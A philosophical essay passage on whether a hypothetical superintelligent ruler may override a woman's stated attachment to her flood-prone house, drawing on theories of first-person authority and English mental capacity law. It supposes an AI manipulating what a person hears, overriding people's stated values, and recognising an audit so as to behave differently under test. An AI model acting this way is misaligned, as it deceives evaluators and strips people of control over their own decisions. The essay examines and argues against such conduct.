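The pang Mara feels when she sees the porch is an urge to stay, while "I'm going to keep this place going" is a commitment. If the ruler arrived at 3 by noting that she skipped painting the porch last spring and swears at the house after every flood, it may have measured her urges correctly but missed her commitment.

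Bilgrami answers the obvious objection, self-deception, by arguing that self-deceived people are right about the belief they report but unaware of another belief that conflicts with it. For example, a woman may believe that she thinks her health is fine, while her friends can see that she is anxious about it. Most people would say that she is wrong about what she believes. Bilgrami says that she does believe she is healthy, but also believes, without being aware of it, that she may be ill.

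This preserves Mara's authority, but the ruler can still grant that she is committed to staying and add that she also unknowingly longs to leave. She can't rule that out from her own point of view. The ruler would then have to choose which of the two attitudes to act on. Mara could say that the ruler should act on the commitment, because she stands by it and answers for it, but this is a claim about what ought to count and doesn't follow from her knowing her own mind.

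Victoria McGeer has a version of agentialism that covers ordinary wants more easily. In her view, someone who says "I want to go to the beach" commits herself to acting accordingly, for instance by going when she can, or to telling people that she has changed her mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her remark that "we are actors as well as observers". People can predict their own conduct well because they can make the predictions come true. McGeer (2007) argues in *The moral development of first-person authority* that an account of this authority should also explain why it matters for functioning well as a rational agent.

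On McGeer's account, other people can hold Mara to what she says. If her brother turns down a job elsewhere because she told him she was staying, he can fairly complain if she sells the house without a word. The account also suggests how to tell a hollow avowal from one she has failed to live up to. Suppose Mara says she will do whatever it takes to keep the house, then neglects to buy a pump. When her brother points this out, she might apologise and buy one, or give another excuse each time he asks. The excuses would suggest she had lied to him or deceived herself. But the ruler can see whether she makes amends or excuses only if it lets her stay for a while.

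### Why a perfect prediction is not an answer

Suppose the ruler has correctly predicted every decision Mara has made for ten years, and now predicts that after a week's thought she will choose to leave. That prediction doesn't make the choice for her, just as a pollster with an equally perfect record can't elect anyone. If a government cancelled an election and installed the pollster's predicted winner, voters would not have chosen their president, even if she was the person they would have elected.

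Agentialists can say something similar about Mara. The ruler's forecast is correct only because of what she will decide, so it can't replace her decision. It is also a forecast of what she would say if she thought the matter through. If the ruler moves her before she does, she never gives that answer, and the ruler can't truthfully tell her that she chose to go.

In *Superintelligence Can’t Solve the Problem of Deciding What You’ll Do*, a post on an internet forum, Nesov (2024) says that a superintelligence could be better than you at working out what you will decide, but it couldn't make decisions that are yours. If it showed you a formal proof that you will do a certain thing, you could ignore the proof and do something else, which would make the proof wrong. The proof could be the reason for your behaviour only if you were the sort of person who does whatever such proofs predict.

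Some simple mathematics makes this clearer. Let *p* be the ruler's prediction of the figure Mara will give for her attachment, and let *f*(*p*) be the figure she gives after hearing it. An announced prediction comes true only if *f*(*p*) = *p*. Three versions of Mara would respond differently:

- Contrary Mara says 6 if she hears a prediction of 4 or less, and 3 if she hears anything higher. No announced prediction can come true, though the ruler could still be right by sealing its forecast in an envelope.
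- Steady Mara starts at 6 and moves a third of the way towards whatever she hears, so *f*(*p*) = 6 + (*p* − 6)/3. If she hears 3, she says 5. Only a prediction of 6 comes true.
- Suggestible Mara repeats whatever she hears, so *f*(*p*) = *p*. Every prediction comes true, whether the ruler says 2 or 9.

Because Mara is suggestible, the ruler could predict her perfectly without knowing anything about her. So when a ruler announces its predictions, their accuracy alone doesn't show that it understands people well.

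Several readers objected to Nesov that a superintelligence needn't show anyone a proof. It could work out what a person would have to hear to decide the way it wanted, and then arrange for her to hear it. One reader compared this to boiling a kettle, where the cook controls the outcome without controlling each bit of water. Nesov replied that someone under such strong manipulation is no longer present to decide. He added that making this precise requires an account of which influences leave a person intact. Another reader asked why the argument wouldn't also rule out help from other people. The question is fair, because Mara's brother influences her too, and we usually still think her decisions are her own.

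Nesov also thought that making one's own decisions is very close to defining one's values. He therefore suspected that plans to impose people's extrapolated volition on them from outside might miss the point. If he is right, the ruler can't complete Mara's values for her by calculating what she would want after more reflection, because some of that reflection would consist of decisions she hasn't made.

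### Verdicts from algorithms

Doyle's *Listening to Algorithms* (2025) begins from the thought that something is out of place when people hand an inquiry into their own minds to an AI. He compares this with the use of algorithms in criminal law. In both cases, he says, people feel entitled to be treated as exceptions to a verdict that rests on a certain kind of evidence. He looks for an account of first-person authority that would justify this feeling.

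Legal philosophers often illustrate the problem with a prison yard where 99 of 100 prisoners attack a guard and nobody can tell which one stood aside. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, but most people think a court shouldn't convict any of them on that figure alone.

Mara might feel the same if the ruler told her that 99 out of 100 people with her age, income and history care less about their homes than they say. She could reply that she may be the hundredth. An agentialist could add that facts about the other 99 don't settle a question she is still deciding.

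The comparison with the prisoner becomes weaker as the ruler learns more about Mara. One problem with the evidence against the prisoner is that it would be the same if he were innocent. But the ruler also has Mara's diaries and thirty years of her choices, which would probably have been different if she had cared more about the house. Mara can't dismiss these as statistics about other people, but she can still say that they show what she has valued so far, and that she is now deciding whether to go on valuing it.

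Doyle also discussed the subject in *Might Technology Undermine First-Person Authority?*, in the journal *Erkenntnis*. Ning Fan replied there with *Why AI is not an Epistemic Authority Regarding Our Own Minds* (2025), and Doyle's answer, *Don't Take their Word for it*, is forthcoming in the same journal.

Someone could defend the claim in Fan's title by arguing either that AI isn't reliable enough about people's minds or that reliability isn't what gives people authority over their own minds. The first argument might hold for today's systems, but it wouldn't help Mara against a ruler that reads people better than they read themselves, so she needs an argument of the second kind. Doyle is sympathetic to the second idea; he is also working on a paper called *First-Person Authority is Not Epistemic Authority*.

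### Discomfort with impersonal decisions

In *Uncomfortable Decisions*, Bloom and Paul tell a joke about a behavioural economist agonising over a job offer. A friend reminds her that she teaches decision-making and says she should list the pros and cons, weight each one and add them up. "For God's sake," she yells, "this is serious!"

Bloom and Paul think that people dislike leaving important decisions to anything impersonal, such as a formula, a coin or an AI, even when they welcome information from it. They cite research in which people were uncomfortable tossing a coin to decide whose life to save, but happy to toss one to choose between the opera and the theatre. They imagine a benevolent AI that works out which job would make the economist happier and, for a small extra fee, turns down the other for her.

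Paul and Bloom both expect people to want to make the final choice themselves. Paul thinks people also want to imagine living each life before they choose, and that numbers from an AI can't replace this, but Bloom thinks people will be satisfied if they trust the data and make the choice themselves. Neither offers an experiment of their own, and both agree that it would take more research to show what people actually want.

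Even if everyone felt this discomfort, it would show that people want to decide for themselves, not that they create their values by deciding. A benevolent ruler should count that desire along with their other preferences. Bloom and Paul also mention a finding that bears more directly on agentialism. People who choose between two things they like about equally tend afterwards to prefer the one they chose, so choosing can change preferences. But this happens even when people don't know what they are choosing. They can't have reasons for such a choice, so this doesn't look like the reasoned making up of one's mind that Moran describes.

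### Hard choices

The philosopher Ruth Chang has described choices in which there may be no prior answer to discover. Suppose Mara is choosing between staying in her house next door to her brother and moving to a dry flat with a workshop, where she could take up furniture-making again. Neither seems better to her. If they were equal, a slightly lower rent would make the flat better. But she may find that the cheaper flat is still no better than the house. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Chang argued that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equal. She calls such options "on a par".

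The ruler's single scale cannot represent options that are on a par, since two numbers are either equal or one is larger. A range would represent her situation better. Perhaps her reasons support any value from 3 to 6 for staying. The expected flood loss of 4 falls inside that range, and so would a loss of 4.2. More of her letters and purchases would narrow the range if it only reflected the ruler's ignorance, but no amount of such evidence will narrow it if the options really are on a par.

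Chang argues in later work, including *Hard Choices* (2017), that people can settle choices like this by committing to one option, which gives them a reason for it that they didn't have before. Committing to life beside her brother can make staying the better choice for Mara. Until she commits, there is no fact about which option is better for her, so even a ruler that knows everything about her can't know which one is.

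This is the clearest case in which the ruler's knowledge gives it no advantage, but Chang thinks that people can create reasons in this way only when their other reasons don't settle the choice. If the cellar wall is about to collapse, Mara can't make staying a good idea by committing to it.

Other philosophers explain hard choices differently. John Broome has argued that the word "better" is vague, so it may be indeterminate which option is better. Another possibility is that one option is better but the chooser doesn't know which, in which case the ruler might be able to find out. Mara can't tell by introspection which explanation fits her choice, because not knowing which option is better might feel just like choosing between options on a par. The ruler could check whether its estimate keeps shifting towards one option as it learns more about her. If it remains undecided, that is some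 reason to think that the choice is hers to settle.

### Whether deciding gives her better knowledge

Gertler, in *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency*, defends the rival view that people's knowledge of their own attitudes rests on ordinary evidence or on reliable processes. She adapts an example from Burge to describe two jurors. Both know that they believe the defendant is guilty, and both then realise that the evidence is weak. The first juror stops believing it at once. The second still finds himself thinking of the defendant as guilty, and to get rid of the belief he has to keep picturing the defendant asleep in bed at the time of the crime.

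Burge thought the second juror's difficulty shows that he knew his belief only from the outside, as an observer would. Gertler answers that both jurors could have discovered the belief in the same way, perhaps by picturing the defendant and noticing that he seemed guilty. They differ only afterwards, in how their reasons affect the belief. The first juror is in what Gertler calls the "agential position", meaning that she can directly do what she has reason to do.

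Gertler compares this with a Marine who lost an arm in Afghanistan. Before his injury, the Marine could see an officer and simply salute. To salute with his mechanical arm, he has to think about flexing a biceps that is no longer there. He has the same reason to salute, but he can now act on it only indirectly.

If Gertler is right, Mara's ability to decide doesn't give her a special kind of knowledge. Her evidence about her attitudes is of the same general kind as the ruler's, so the ruler can again ask whose estimate has the smaller error. Gertler argues that empiricists can also explain the difference between the jurors, so that difference gives us no reason to prefer agentialism. She doesn't claim to have refuted agentialism.

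Gertler's account still allows Mara to keep or drop her intention to stay directly, on the basis of her reasons, while the ruler can change it only indirectly, by telling her things or altering her circumstances. So even someone who agrees with Gertler can say that Mara determines whether she intends to stay. This doesn't make her a better judge of her feelings, but the ruler can't form the intention for her.

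### What people cannot decide to feel

Agentialists' best examples are beliefs and intentions, but Mara's dispute with the ruler is about an attachment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites several critics who doubt that the transparency method works for desires. Mara can agree that the flat is warm, dry and close to the shops, and still not want it. She can conclude that no house is worth grieving over, and grieve anyway. She is then much like Gertler's second juror. She could weaken the attachment by spending less time at home, but she can't end it just by seeing a reason to.

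Mara can decide to stay without deciding how strongly she is attached to the house. Saying "I'm staying" can settle her intention, but "my attachment is 6" is partly an estimate of how much she would miss the house, and she may be wrong about that. She has more control over what she is willing to give up. If she resolves to refuse any offer below twice the market price, and keeps to it, the ruler can measure that more reliably than a feeling. Even then, a resolution about money would capture only part of what the house means to her.

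The philosophers Nishi Shah and David Velleman pointed out that considering a question can give a person a new belief instead of revealing the one she had. Similarly, Mara may have come to value the house at 5 during her week of thinking, and the ruler's earlier figure could have been correct at the time. She would then have a good reason to ask for a new decision, but she couldn't say that the ruler had misread her when it made the old one.

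A ruler might worry that citizens would keep changing their minds in order to win. McGeer's account partly answers this worry, because people who make commitments have to live up to them. If Mara commits herself to the house at the hearing and then ignores the next flood, she gives everyone, including herself, a reason to doubt what she said.

### Which challenges this view supports

On the agentialist view, Mara has her strongest case when she disputes what one of her values means in a particular situation, such as whether a dry flat would make her more independent. If her past doesn't settle this, she can decide what independence will mean for her, and the ruler would have to ask her. The same goes for hard choices, and for whether she intends to carry on with something she has valued until now.

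She has weaker grounds for saying that the ruler has mistaken her reasons. Why she repainted the porch every spring is a fact about the past, and the ruler may understand it better than she does. But whether she is now staying for her brother's sake is partly up to her. The view gives only limited support to her claim that the figure is 6 and not 3, because she can't choose how strongly she feels.

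This view doesn't support some of her other objections. "I would be miserable in a flat" is still a prediction. She can't make her neighbours stay by resolving to stay near them, and she can't decide how much danger the rescue crews should face just by committing herself to an answer.

### Acting on a commitment in advance

The ruler could accept everything agentialists say about commitments and still act before Mara makes one. Suppose it is 99% sure that she would choose the flat after a week's thought, so it sends the removal van today. If the forecast is right, she ends up where she would have chosen to live and avoids a week of flood risk.

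People sometimes act on a prediction of what someone else would decide. A friend orders Mara's usual coffee before she arrives, and a surgeon treats an unconscious patient as the patient would have wanted. But little depends on the coffee, and the patient can't answer. The ruler's case differs from both because a great deal depends on Mara's answer and she is able to give it. The ruler could use its forecast to reserve the flat and still ask her before sending the van.

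Moving her first would also spoil the test of the forecast. Once she was living in the flat, she might commit to it because she was already there. The ruler could then cite her commitment as proof that its forecast was right, though she might have chosen the house if it had asked her.

Even so, a ruler that cared only about results could reply that a week's deliberation matters only for what it leads to, which the ruler had already taken into account. Agentialism explains why only Mara can make the commitment, but not why the ruler has to wait for her to make it. To show that it does, she must also argue that she is entitled to decide even when the ruler knows what she will say.

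## The view that authority over one's values is a right

In England, a surgeon must accept an adult patient's refusal of an operation if she is able to make the decision, even when the surgeon knows more medicine and the refusal is foolish. Some philosophers think people have a similar right over their own values. If they are correct, the ruler should wait for Mara's answer even when it can predict what she will say, and should let her 6 stand even if its own 3 is closer to the truth.

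They defend this right for quite different reasons, and some of those reasons protect Mara much better than others.

### Knowing best and being in charge

Estlund (2007) asks in *Democratic Authority*, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He points out that a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and expertise alone doesn't provide it. Most citizens never consented to their government, so a ruler needs some other basis for its authority, and Estlund thinks knowing best can't be that basis.

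Estlund argues that a justification for ruling people must be acceptable to every point of view that isn't crazy or vicious. This excludes the view that one race should rule the others, but not views that are merely mistaken. Suppose one religion is true and its leaders know what God wants. Atheists are then mistaken, but he thinks they may still object to anyone coercing them on the basis of that religion's teaching.

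The economist Bryan Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a much better answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's test came close to assuming what it was meant to prove. Estlund had already granted, in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), that his question sometimes has a satisfactory answer.

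A superintelligent ruler would challenge Estlund's argument more than any human expert does, because the argument relies on reasonable doubt about who the experts are. After thirty years of accurate flood forecasts, it might no longer be reasonable to doubt the ruler's expertise on floods. Doubts about the ruler's figure of 3 for Mara's attachment would be easier to defend, since nobody can check it against a gauge. The example of the doctor still holds, because a patient can agree that her surgeon is the best in the world and still refuse the operation.

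Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* makes a different argument, which doesn't depend on doubting expertise. Obeying an expert helps people only if they can tell what the expert requires more easily than they can work out the answer themselves. In a society with many outlooks, different citizens may also do best by following different experts, so no expert has authority over everyone. This argument works well against human experts, but it mostly wouldn't apply to a ruler that gave clear orders and outdid every specialist.

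Estlund's account of democracy could even count against Mara. He compares democracy to trial by jury. A fair trial that tends to reach the right verdict binds the jailer even when the jury gets it wrong. Similarly, Estlund thinks he would have to pay an unjust tax if a proper democratic process had imposed it after hearing his objections. Mara might likewise have to obey an order based on a mistake about her values, if it came from a procedure that reasonable people could accept. She can answer that no such procedure would make the ruler the final judge of what she values.

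### Rawls on claims that need no backing

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls wrote that free citizens regard themselves as "self-authenticating sources of valid claims", and he explained this by contrasting them with slaves. A slave-owning society may forbid cruelty to slaves, but it does so for the sake of the owners or of society in general, because it doesn't recognise slaves as people who can make claims. A citizen's claim counts because she makes it, as long as it is compatible with justice.

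Suppose the ruler lets Mara stay because its model predicts she will be happier there. She gets what she wanted, but her wish mattered only because it matched the model's prediction. Rawls would start from her claim and then ask how it fits with everyone else's.

However, other valid claims can outweigh a valid claim. Rawls also held people responsible for their own aims and denied that strong feelings alone give anyone a greater claim on society's resources. His account therefore supports Mara's right to speak for herself but does little to show that a 6 should get her more than a 3 would.

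### Feinberg and Raz on deciding for oneself

Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Self* (1986) compares a person to a sovereign state. A person keeps the final say over her own life even if someone else would manage it better, just as a country keeps its right to govern itself even if its neighbour would run the railways better. Feinberg did not base this right on the good it does people, so the ruler can't defeat it by proving that Mara would be better off in the flat.

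He did allow others to step in when a choice isn't really voluntary, for instance because the person is drugged or badly misinformed. The ruler could therefore delay Mara's decision long enough to tell her about the flood risk and make sure she understood it. After that it would have to leave her alone, at least in matters that mainly concern her.

Raz argued that an authority's judgement should pre-empt people's own reasons, but he limited this with the independence condition. An authority is legitimate only on matters where reaching the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself. Choosing whom to marry is an exception, so even a marriage bureau with a perfect record would have no legitimate authority to order two people to marry.

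Feinberg's right is absolute over the matters it covers, whereas Raz's condition depends on what is at stake. Deciding for herself where to live may matter more than avoiding an expected loss of 4, but less than getting out before the cellar wall collapses tonight. Someone has to make that comparison, and Raz offered no list of the matters that belong to the individual. If the ruler wrote the list, it would be setting the limits of its own power. Citizens would do better to write it before they handed over any power.

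### Pettit on the kindly master

In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit argues that an unchecked power to interfere makes people unfree even if nobody uses it. In his example, a slave with a kind master may never be whipped, but he lives as he likes only because the master lets him. Rost concludes that by this standard even a perfectly benevolent superintelligence would dominate citizens who had no effective way to contest its decisions.

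On this view, the ruler's good character can't replace a right of challenge, because without the right citizens would have to depend on that character. The right has to hold even when the ruler is sure it is correct and would rather not hold a hearing.

Pettit's argument covers every kind of challenge, but a right to bring factual and inferential challenges gives citizens little control over the ruler if they can win only by out-reasoning it. A rule that made Mara's word decisive about what she values would give her control over one premise of the decision, even if she argued badly.

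### Bettcher on answering for one's attitudes

The philosopher Talia Mae Bettcher thinks that the authority of avowals is ethical rather than epistemic. She developed the idea in *Trans Identities and First-Person Authority* (2009), which argues that trans people have first-person authority over their own gender. *Bedrock Gender* quotes a passage in which she extends this authority to many of a person's attitudes, values and commitments.

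People give Mara's own word priority on whether she is sad, but not on whether she is tall. According to Bettcher, they do this because Mara publicly vouches for an attitude and takes responsibility for it when she avows it, not because she is more accurate about it. A ruler that announced "Mara doesn't really care about that house" would be speaking for her on something that only she can answer for, and this could wrong her even if the claim were true.

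*Ethical First-Person Authority and The Moral Status of Rejecting* objects that this view implies a duty never to reject what people say about themselves, which is too strong. It proposes a weaker authority, under which a person earns a right to recognition if her statement survives attempts to defeat it. *First-Person Authority over Gender* (2026) argues that ethical authority isn't enough and that people also need epistemic authority, though not an absolute kind.

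Ethical authority might not be enough for Mara. A ruler could politely avoid ever contradicting her, record her 6 beside her name, and still use 3 in its calculations.

### A presumption that her word is true

The ruler would need a rule for when it may reject an avowal. Doyle thinks hearers should presume that an avowal is true, and reject it only if they have both evidence that it is false and evidence for a specific explanation of how the speaker went wrong.

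Suppose Doyle tells you that your friend Tom is upset because the Houston Astros lost. If you know that Tom doesn't follow baseball, you have enough reason not to believe it. But suppose Doyle says he wants a coffee, and you know that he doesn't drink coffee. Doyle thinks you should still believe him unless you have grounds for an explanation of what has misled him, such as that he is drunk or trying to fit in.

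Doyle's rule would change Mara's case a great deal. When the ruler treated her report as evidence, its more accurate 3 outweighed her 6. Under the rule, the 3 would only be evidence that she is wrong, and the ruler would also have to show what had misled her. Doyle states the rule for current conscious states, so it fits "I want to stay" better than it fits a figure for a lifelong attachment. He also lets hearers keep their explanation to themselves, but a ruler should have to state its explanation so that Mara can reply.

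Doyle devised this rule to answer Barz (2018), who argued in *Is There Anything to the Authority Thesis?* that no version of first-person authority is both true and important. One version, that nobody can reasonably doubt an avowal, is false. In one of Barz's examples, the victim of an initiation trick expects a red-hot poker, feels an ice cube on her stomach and shouts that she is in pain. The people holding the ice have good reason to doubt her. Another version, that people may believe an avowal when they have no reason to doubt it, is true but unimportant, because the same goes for most of what anyone tells them, including claims about other people's minds.

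Barz (2023), in *Still Pessimistic About First-Person Authority*, objects to Doyle's rule. Ralph, a professor, says he believes that women are as intelligent as men, but he constantly treats them as less intelligent. He may be lying to keep his colleagues' respect, or deceiving himself to protect his self-image. If the evidence supports both explanations equally, nobody is entitled to either, so under the rule we should believe Ralph, which seems absurd. Relaxing the rule to require only evidence that some explanation exists wouldn't help, because every mistake has a cause and the requirement would add nothing.

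This objection is strong against Doyle's rule as an account of what hearers should believe, but weaker against it as a limit on power. A juror can think a defendant is probably guilty and still vote to acquit, and few people reject the presumption of innocence because it sometimes frees the guilty. A ruler that followed Doyle's rule would sometimes have to accept a statement like Ralph's, and some citizens would stay in houses that meant less to them than they said. That may be acceptable, because the rule stops the ruler from overriding people whenever its estimate of what they value differs from their own.

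### Whether the ruler could always explain her away

A superintelligence could probably produce a plausible explanation for almost any avowal it disagreed with. It could point out that Mara has turned down two good offers and so needs to believe that the house is worth it, that she romanticises it in her diaries, that she is still grieving for her grandmother, and that she has always been stubborn. But all of this could be true of a woman whose attachment really was 6.

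The strength of the ruler's explanation as evidence of error depends on how often the ruler could explain away a true statement. Suppose citizens are right about their attachments 90% of the time, and the ruler can find a persuasive explanation of error for 95% of false statements and 80% of true ones. If it finds one for Mara's statement, the probability that she is right falls from 90% to about 88%. If stricter requirements meant that the ruler could explain only 60% of false statements and 2% of true ones, finding an explanation would lower the probability to about 23%.

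Auditors could try to measure these rates. They could find people who stated a preference and then gave up something substantial for it, such as a large sum offered for their house. The auditors would then ask the ruler to explain why those statements were false, without telling it what the people did next. If it gave convincing explanations for most of them, its explanation about Mara would deserve little weight. The test could fail if the ruler recognised it and behaved differently.

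### What standard of proof would stop it

English civil courts normally decide on the balance of probabilities, so a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not. Criminal courts require near certainty, and American courts have an intermediate standard called "clear and convincing evidence". If the ruler's stricter explanation leaves a 23% chance that Mara is right, the ruler is 77% sure that she is wrong. That is enough to reject her claim on the balance of probabilities, but not if the ruler has to be 90% sure.

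A higher percentage would restrain an unsure ruler. It wouldn't restrain one that was 99% sure, or one that wrongly thought it was. Citizens would therefore also need rules about what the ruler may use as evidence. These would be sensible:

- The evidence must be about Mara herself. It isn't enough that most people like her overstate their attachments.
- The ruler may not treat her disagreement with its estimate as a sign that she is confused.
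- It must say what she would have done differently if her attachment really were 6.
- Someone other than the ruler must be able to check this, and Mara must have a chance to reply.

"If the house meant that much to her, she wouldn't have asked an agent to sell it last month" could meet this standard if there is an agent who can confirm it. "She is in denial" would fail because it would fit anything she did. Sometimes the ruler would know that she was mistaken but be unable to show it in a form that anyone could check, and under these rules it would have to accept her figure.

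### Mental capacity in English law

Doctors have long known more than their patients, so the law has had to decide when professionals may overrule someone who disagrees with them. In England and Wales the main rules are in the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. Everyone must assume that a person has capacity, the ability to make the decision in question, unless somebody shows on the balance of probabilities that she lacks it. An unwise decision isn't enough to show that. She lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain leaves her unable to understand, remember or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate her choice.

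This test sets a minimum and doesn't compare people with anyone cleverer. Mara passes if she can follow an explanation in simple language. Reasoning less well than a superintelligence isn't an impairment of the brain, so she would keep her capacity however much better the ruler reasoned. An adult with capacity can refuse medical treatment for any reason or none.

Section 4 of the Act applies to people who lack capacity. Whoever decides for such a person must act in her best interests and encourage her to take part in the decision. They must consider her past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything relevant she wrote down while she had capacity, and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced her. They must also consult the people who care for her, where practicable and appropriate. The Act doesn't specify how much weight to give any of this.

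In *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James* (2013), the UK Supreme Court considered the case of Mr James, who was on a ventilator and had lost the capacity to decide about his treatment. His hospital wanted permission to withhold painful treatments, including resuscitation, if he got worse. His family said that he still enjoyed their visits and would want to go on living. The Supreme Court held that the aim was to make the right choice for him as an individual, and that the Court of Appeal had been wrong to ask what a reasonable patient would want. It said that a treatment that didn't cure him could still be worthwhile if it gave him a life that he would think worth living.

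Mr James's family nevertheless lost. He died before the Supreme Court heard the case, and it agreed that his condition had worsened so much by the time of the earlier appeal that the treatments were no longer in his interests.

The court also noted that patients can refuse treatments but can't order doctors to provide them. Mara's challenge has a similar limit. Refusing to leave her house is like refusing an operation. If she wanted the ruler to raise the house above the flood line, she would be asking for other people's labour and materials, and her right to speak for her own values wouldn't settle whether she should get them.

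### Mr B's foot

*Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B* (2015) shows how a court can handle such a dispute when nearly every professional disagrees with the patient. Mr B was 73 and had a severe infection in his foot. Surgeons expected him to die within days or weeks unless they amputated, and one doctor guessed very roughly that he might live another three years if they did. He refused. He had been mentally ill since his twenties and heard the voices of angels and the Virgin Mary. He believed his leg would heal if the hospital looked after it properly and let him use it.

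The judge, Peter Jackson, found that Mr B lacked the capacity to decide, so the court had to decide whether the operation was in his best interests. The hospital argued that his wishes deserved very little weight because they were closely connected with his illness. A psychiatrist supported the operation by a very fine margin, then told the court that he didn't really know where the balance lay. Even the Official Solicitor, who represented Mr B, narrowly favoured it.

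Jackson went to the hospital and talked to Mr B for more than an hour. Mr B told him that he wasn't afraid of dying and didn't want to end up in a nursing home, and said, "Even if I'm going to die, I don't want the operation." Jackson wrote, "There is a difference between fighting on someone's behalf and just fighting them." He refused permission to amputate against Mr B's will, though the surgeons could still operate if Mr B changed his mind.

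Mr B was wrong about his leg, but his refusal didn't depend on the mistake, because he told the judge he would refuse the operation even if he would die without it. If he had refused only because he expected to recover, correcting him would have removed his reason. The ruler could similarly ask Mara whether she would still want to stay if the flood risk were as high as it says.

The hospital had the kind of explanation Doyle's rule requires, since Mr B's illness plainly affected his thinking. Jackson accepted this as a reason to find that Mr B lacked capacity, but refused to discount his values automatically because of it. He wrote that imagining Mr B without his illness and unusual beliefs made no more sense than imagining "an unmusical Mozart". Explaining where a value came from doesn't show that the person lacks it. If the ruler discovers that Mara's love of the house began with her grief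 for her grandmother, it hasn't shown that 6 is too high.

Other facts besides Mr B's wishes counted in his favour. The surgeons would have had to sedate him to overcome his resistance, he could never have gone home, and he might have spent much of his remaining life recovering. Judges had usually approved life-saving treatment in such cases, according to Mills & Reeve's *Court of Protection judge upholds wishes and feelings of a person* (2019). In 2014 the Court of Appeal let stand a ruling that amputation was in the interests of an 83-year-old woman with diabetes, according to Hodge Jones & Allen's *Court rules out enforced amputation despite lack of capacity*. So Mr B's case shows only that a person's wishes can prevail over professional advice.

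The Law Commission, which advises on reforming English law, had proposed that decision-makers assume a person's wishes determine her best interests unless there is good reason to think otherwise. Jackson thought people would simply argue about what counted as a good reason. A ruler bound by such a vague presumption would find good reasons to override a person's wishes. Doyle's rule is less open to this because the only reason it accepts is evidence of a particular mistake.

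### Will and preferences

The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities goes further than English law. Article 12 gives disabled people the same legal capacity as everyone else, and requires that measures affecting it respect their "rights, will and preferences". In General Comment No. 1 (2014), the convention's monitoring committee concluded that poor decision-making skills never justify taking away someone's legal right to decide. It said that states should help people make their own decisions and stop appointing others to decide for them. If nobody can establish what a person wants after significant efforts, decisions should be based on the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of the person's "best interests".

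Under the best-interests approach, a decision-maker can listen to a person's wishes and then do what seems best for her, whereas the committee requires the decision-maker to look for what she herself would choose. The ruler would be an excellent interpreter of people's wills, but the committee allows interpretation only after serious efforts to learn the person's will have failed. Mara can speak, so the ruler would have to go by what she tells it.

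People's wishes can still be hard to interpret when they conflict or rest on mistakes. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Getting the stages of the capacity test in the right order* discusses a man of about 42 who strongly objected in 2021 to having both legs amputated below the knee. He thought he would get better without surgery, while his doctors expected life-threatening kidney and heart failure very soon. If he objected only because he expected to recover, his objection didn't show that he would rather die than lose his legs. An interpreter would have to choose between what he was saying and what he probably wanted most, and a ruler making that choice could again rely on its own judgement.

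The United Kingdom has ratified the convention, but Parliament hasn't made it part of domestic law, and the committee's comments don't bind English courts. The convention may still have influenced those courts. In *More presumptions please*, Auckland and Ruck Keene (2015) compared English decisions with Article 12. Ruck Keene (2021) recalls in *Best interests, wishes and feelings and the Court of Protection 2015-2020* that the two could see a presumption in favour of following people's wishes emerging in practice.

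### The change in 2026

A recent ruling concerns people who live under close supervision in care homes and similar places. If their living arrangements deprive them of liberty, the state must provide safeguards, including a way to challenge the arrangements. In *Cheshire West* (2014), the Supreme Court had held that people are deprived of liberty if carers supervise and control them continuously and they aren't free to leave, whether or not they object.

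In June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously overruled that decision, as Souresh and Cairns (2026) report in *A new era for detention in care*. The judgment alarmed disability charities, according to the International Bar Association's *UK Supreme Court judgment prompts alarm and concern for vulnerable people* (2026).

People's objections now seem to carry more weight, and Promoting Open Justice in the Court of Protection reports two examples. *P’s objections to early evening curfew are “compelling” evidence* (2026) describes a judge who treated a person's protests against an early evening curfew as "compelling" evidence of a deprivation of liberty. It also criticizes judges' reasoning on the subject as often hard to follow. *Contesting deprivation of liberty post-AGNI* (2026) describes a judge who noted that a woman was "objecting as loudly and frequently as her condition enables her to do"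 and called the case a perfect example of why the state has to provide safeguards.

This helps people who protest, but it could leave out those who have given up or never learned that they could protest. A superintelligent ruler that protected people's values only when they objected would have the same problem on a larger scale. It would give Mara a hearing but move out a shy neighbour whose attachment was just as strong.

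### Incapacity and childhood

A right to speak for one's own values can't work the same way for everyone. Someone in a coma can't speak, and a person with advanced dementia may say something different every hour. English law already deals with such cases without giving up the right for everybody else. As Jackson put it, a finding of incapacity isn't an "off-switch" for a person's rights. He added that control over one's own life may matter even more to someone who has little control left.

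Children are a more worrying comparison. The powers in the 2005 Act mostly don't extend to people under 16. English courts let a younger child consent to treatment if she understands it well enough, but they can overrule her refusal. The ruler might argue that adults are to it as children are to adults, and that it should treat them accordingly.

But parents don't have authority over their children just because they are wiser. A forty-year-old woman's mother may still know far more than she does about money, health and people, but she can't order her daughter to move house. Parental authority ends when the child reaches a certain level of competence, even if the parent remains far ahead. It is also meant to prepare children to do without it. A ruler that planned to govern adults for ever because it would always be cleverer couldn't claim to be acting like a parent.

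### Harm to others

Feinberg's right covers only what mainly concerns the person herself, and Mara's house also concerns the rescue crews. She could try to change this by signing a declaration that nobody has to rescue her, but the crews might come anyway, because few people could listen to someone drowning and stay at home.

It therefore helps to separate what Mara values from what others owe her because of it. The right could require the ruler to accept that her attachment is 6, but the ruler could still count the danger to the crews as well, or charge her for the extra risk. If each person's figure automatically decided the outcome, people would also have a reason to exaggerate.

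This leaves the ruler a good deal of freedom, because almost any private decision affects somebody else a little, and a superintelligence would be very good at finding out how. Citizens would need a threshold, so that a decision about someone's living room didn't become a public question just because it slightly affected a neighbour's view.

### Hearings that change nothing

A ruler could follow all these rules and still do what it had always intended. Judges often say that they look at a decision from the person's point of view, but Ruck Keene observes that someone could do that and still decide against what the person wants.

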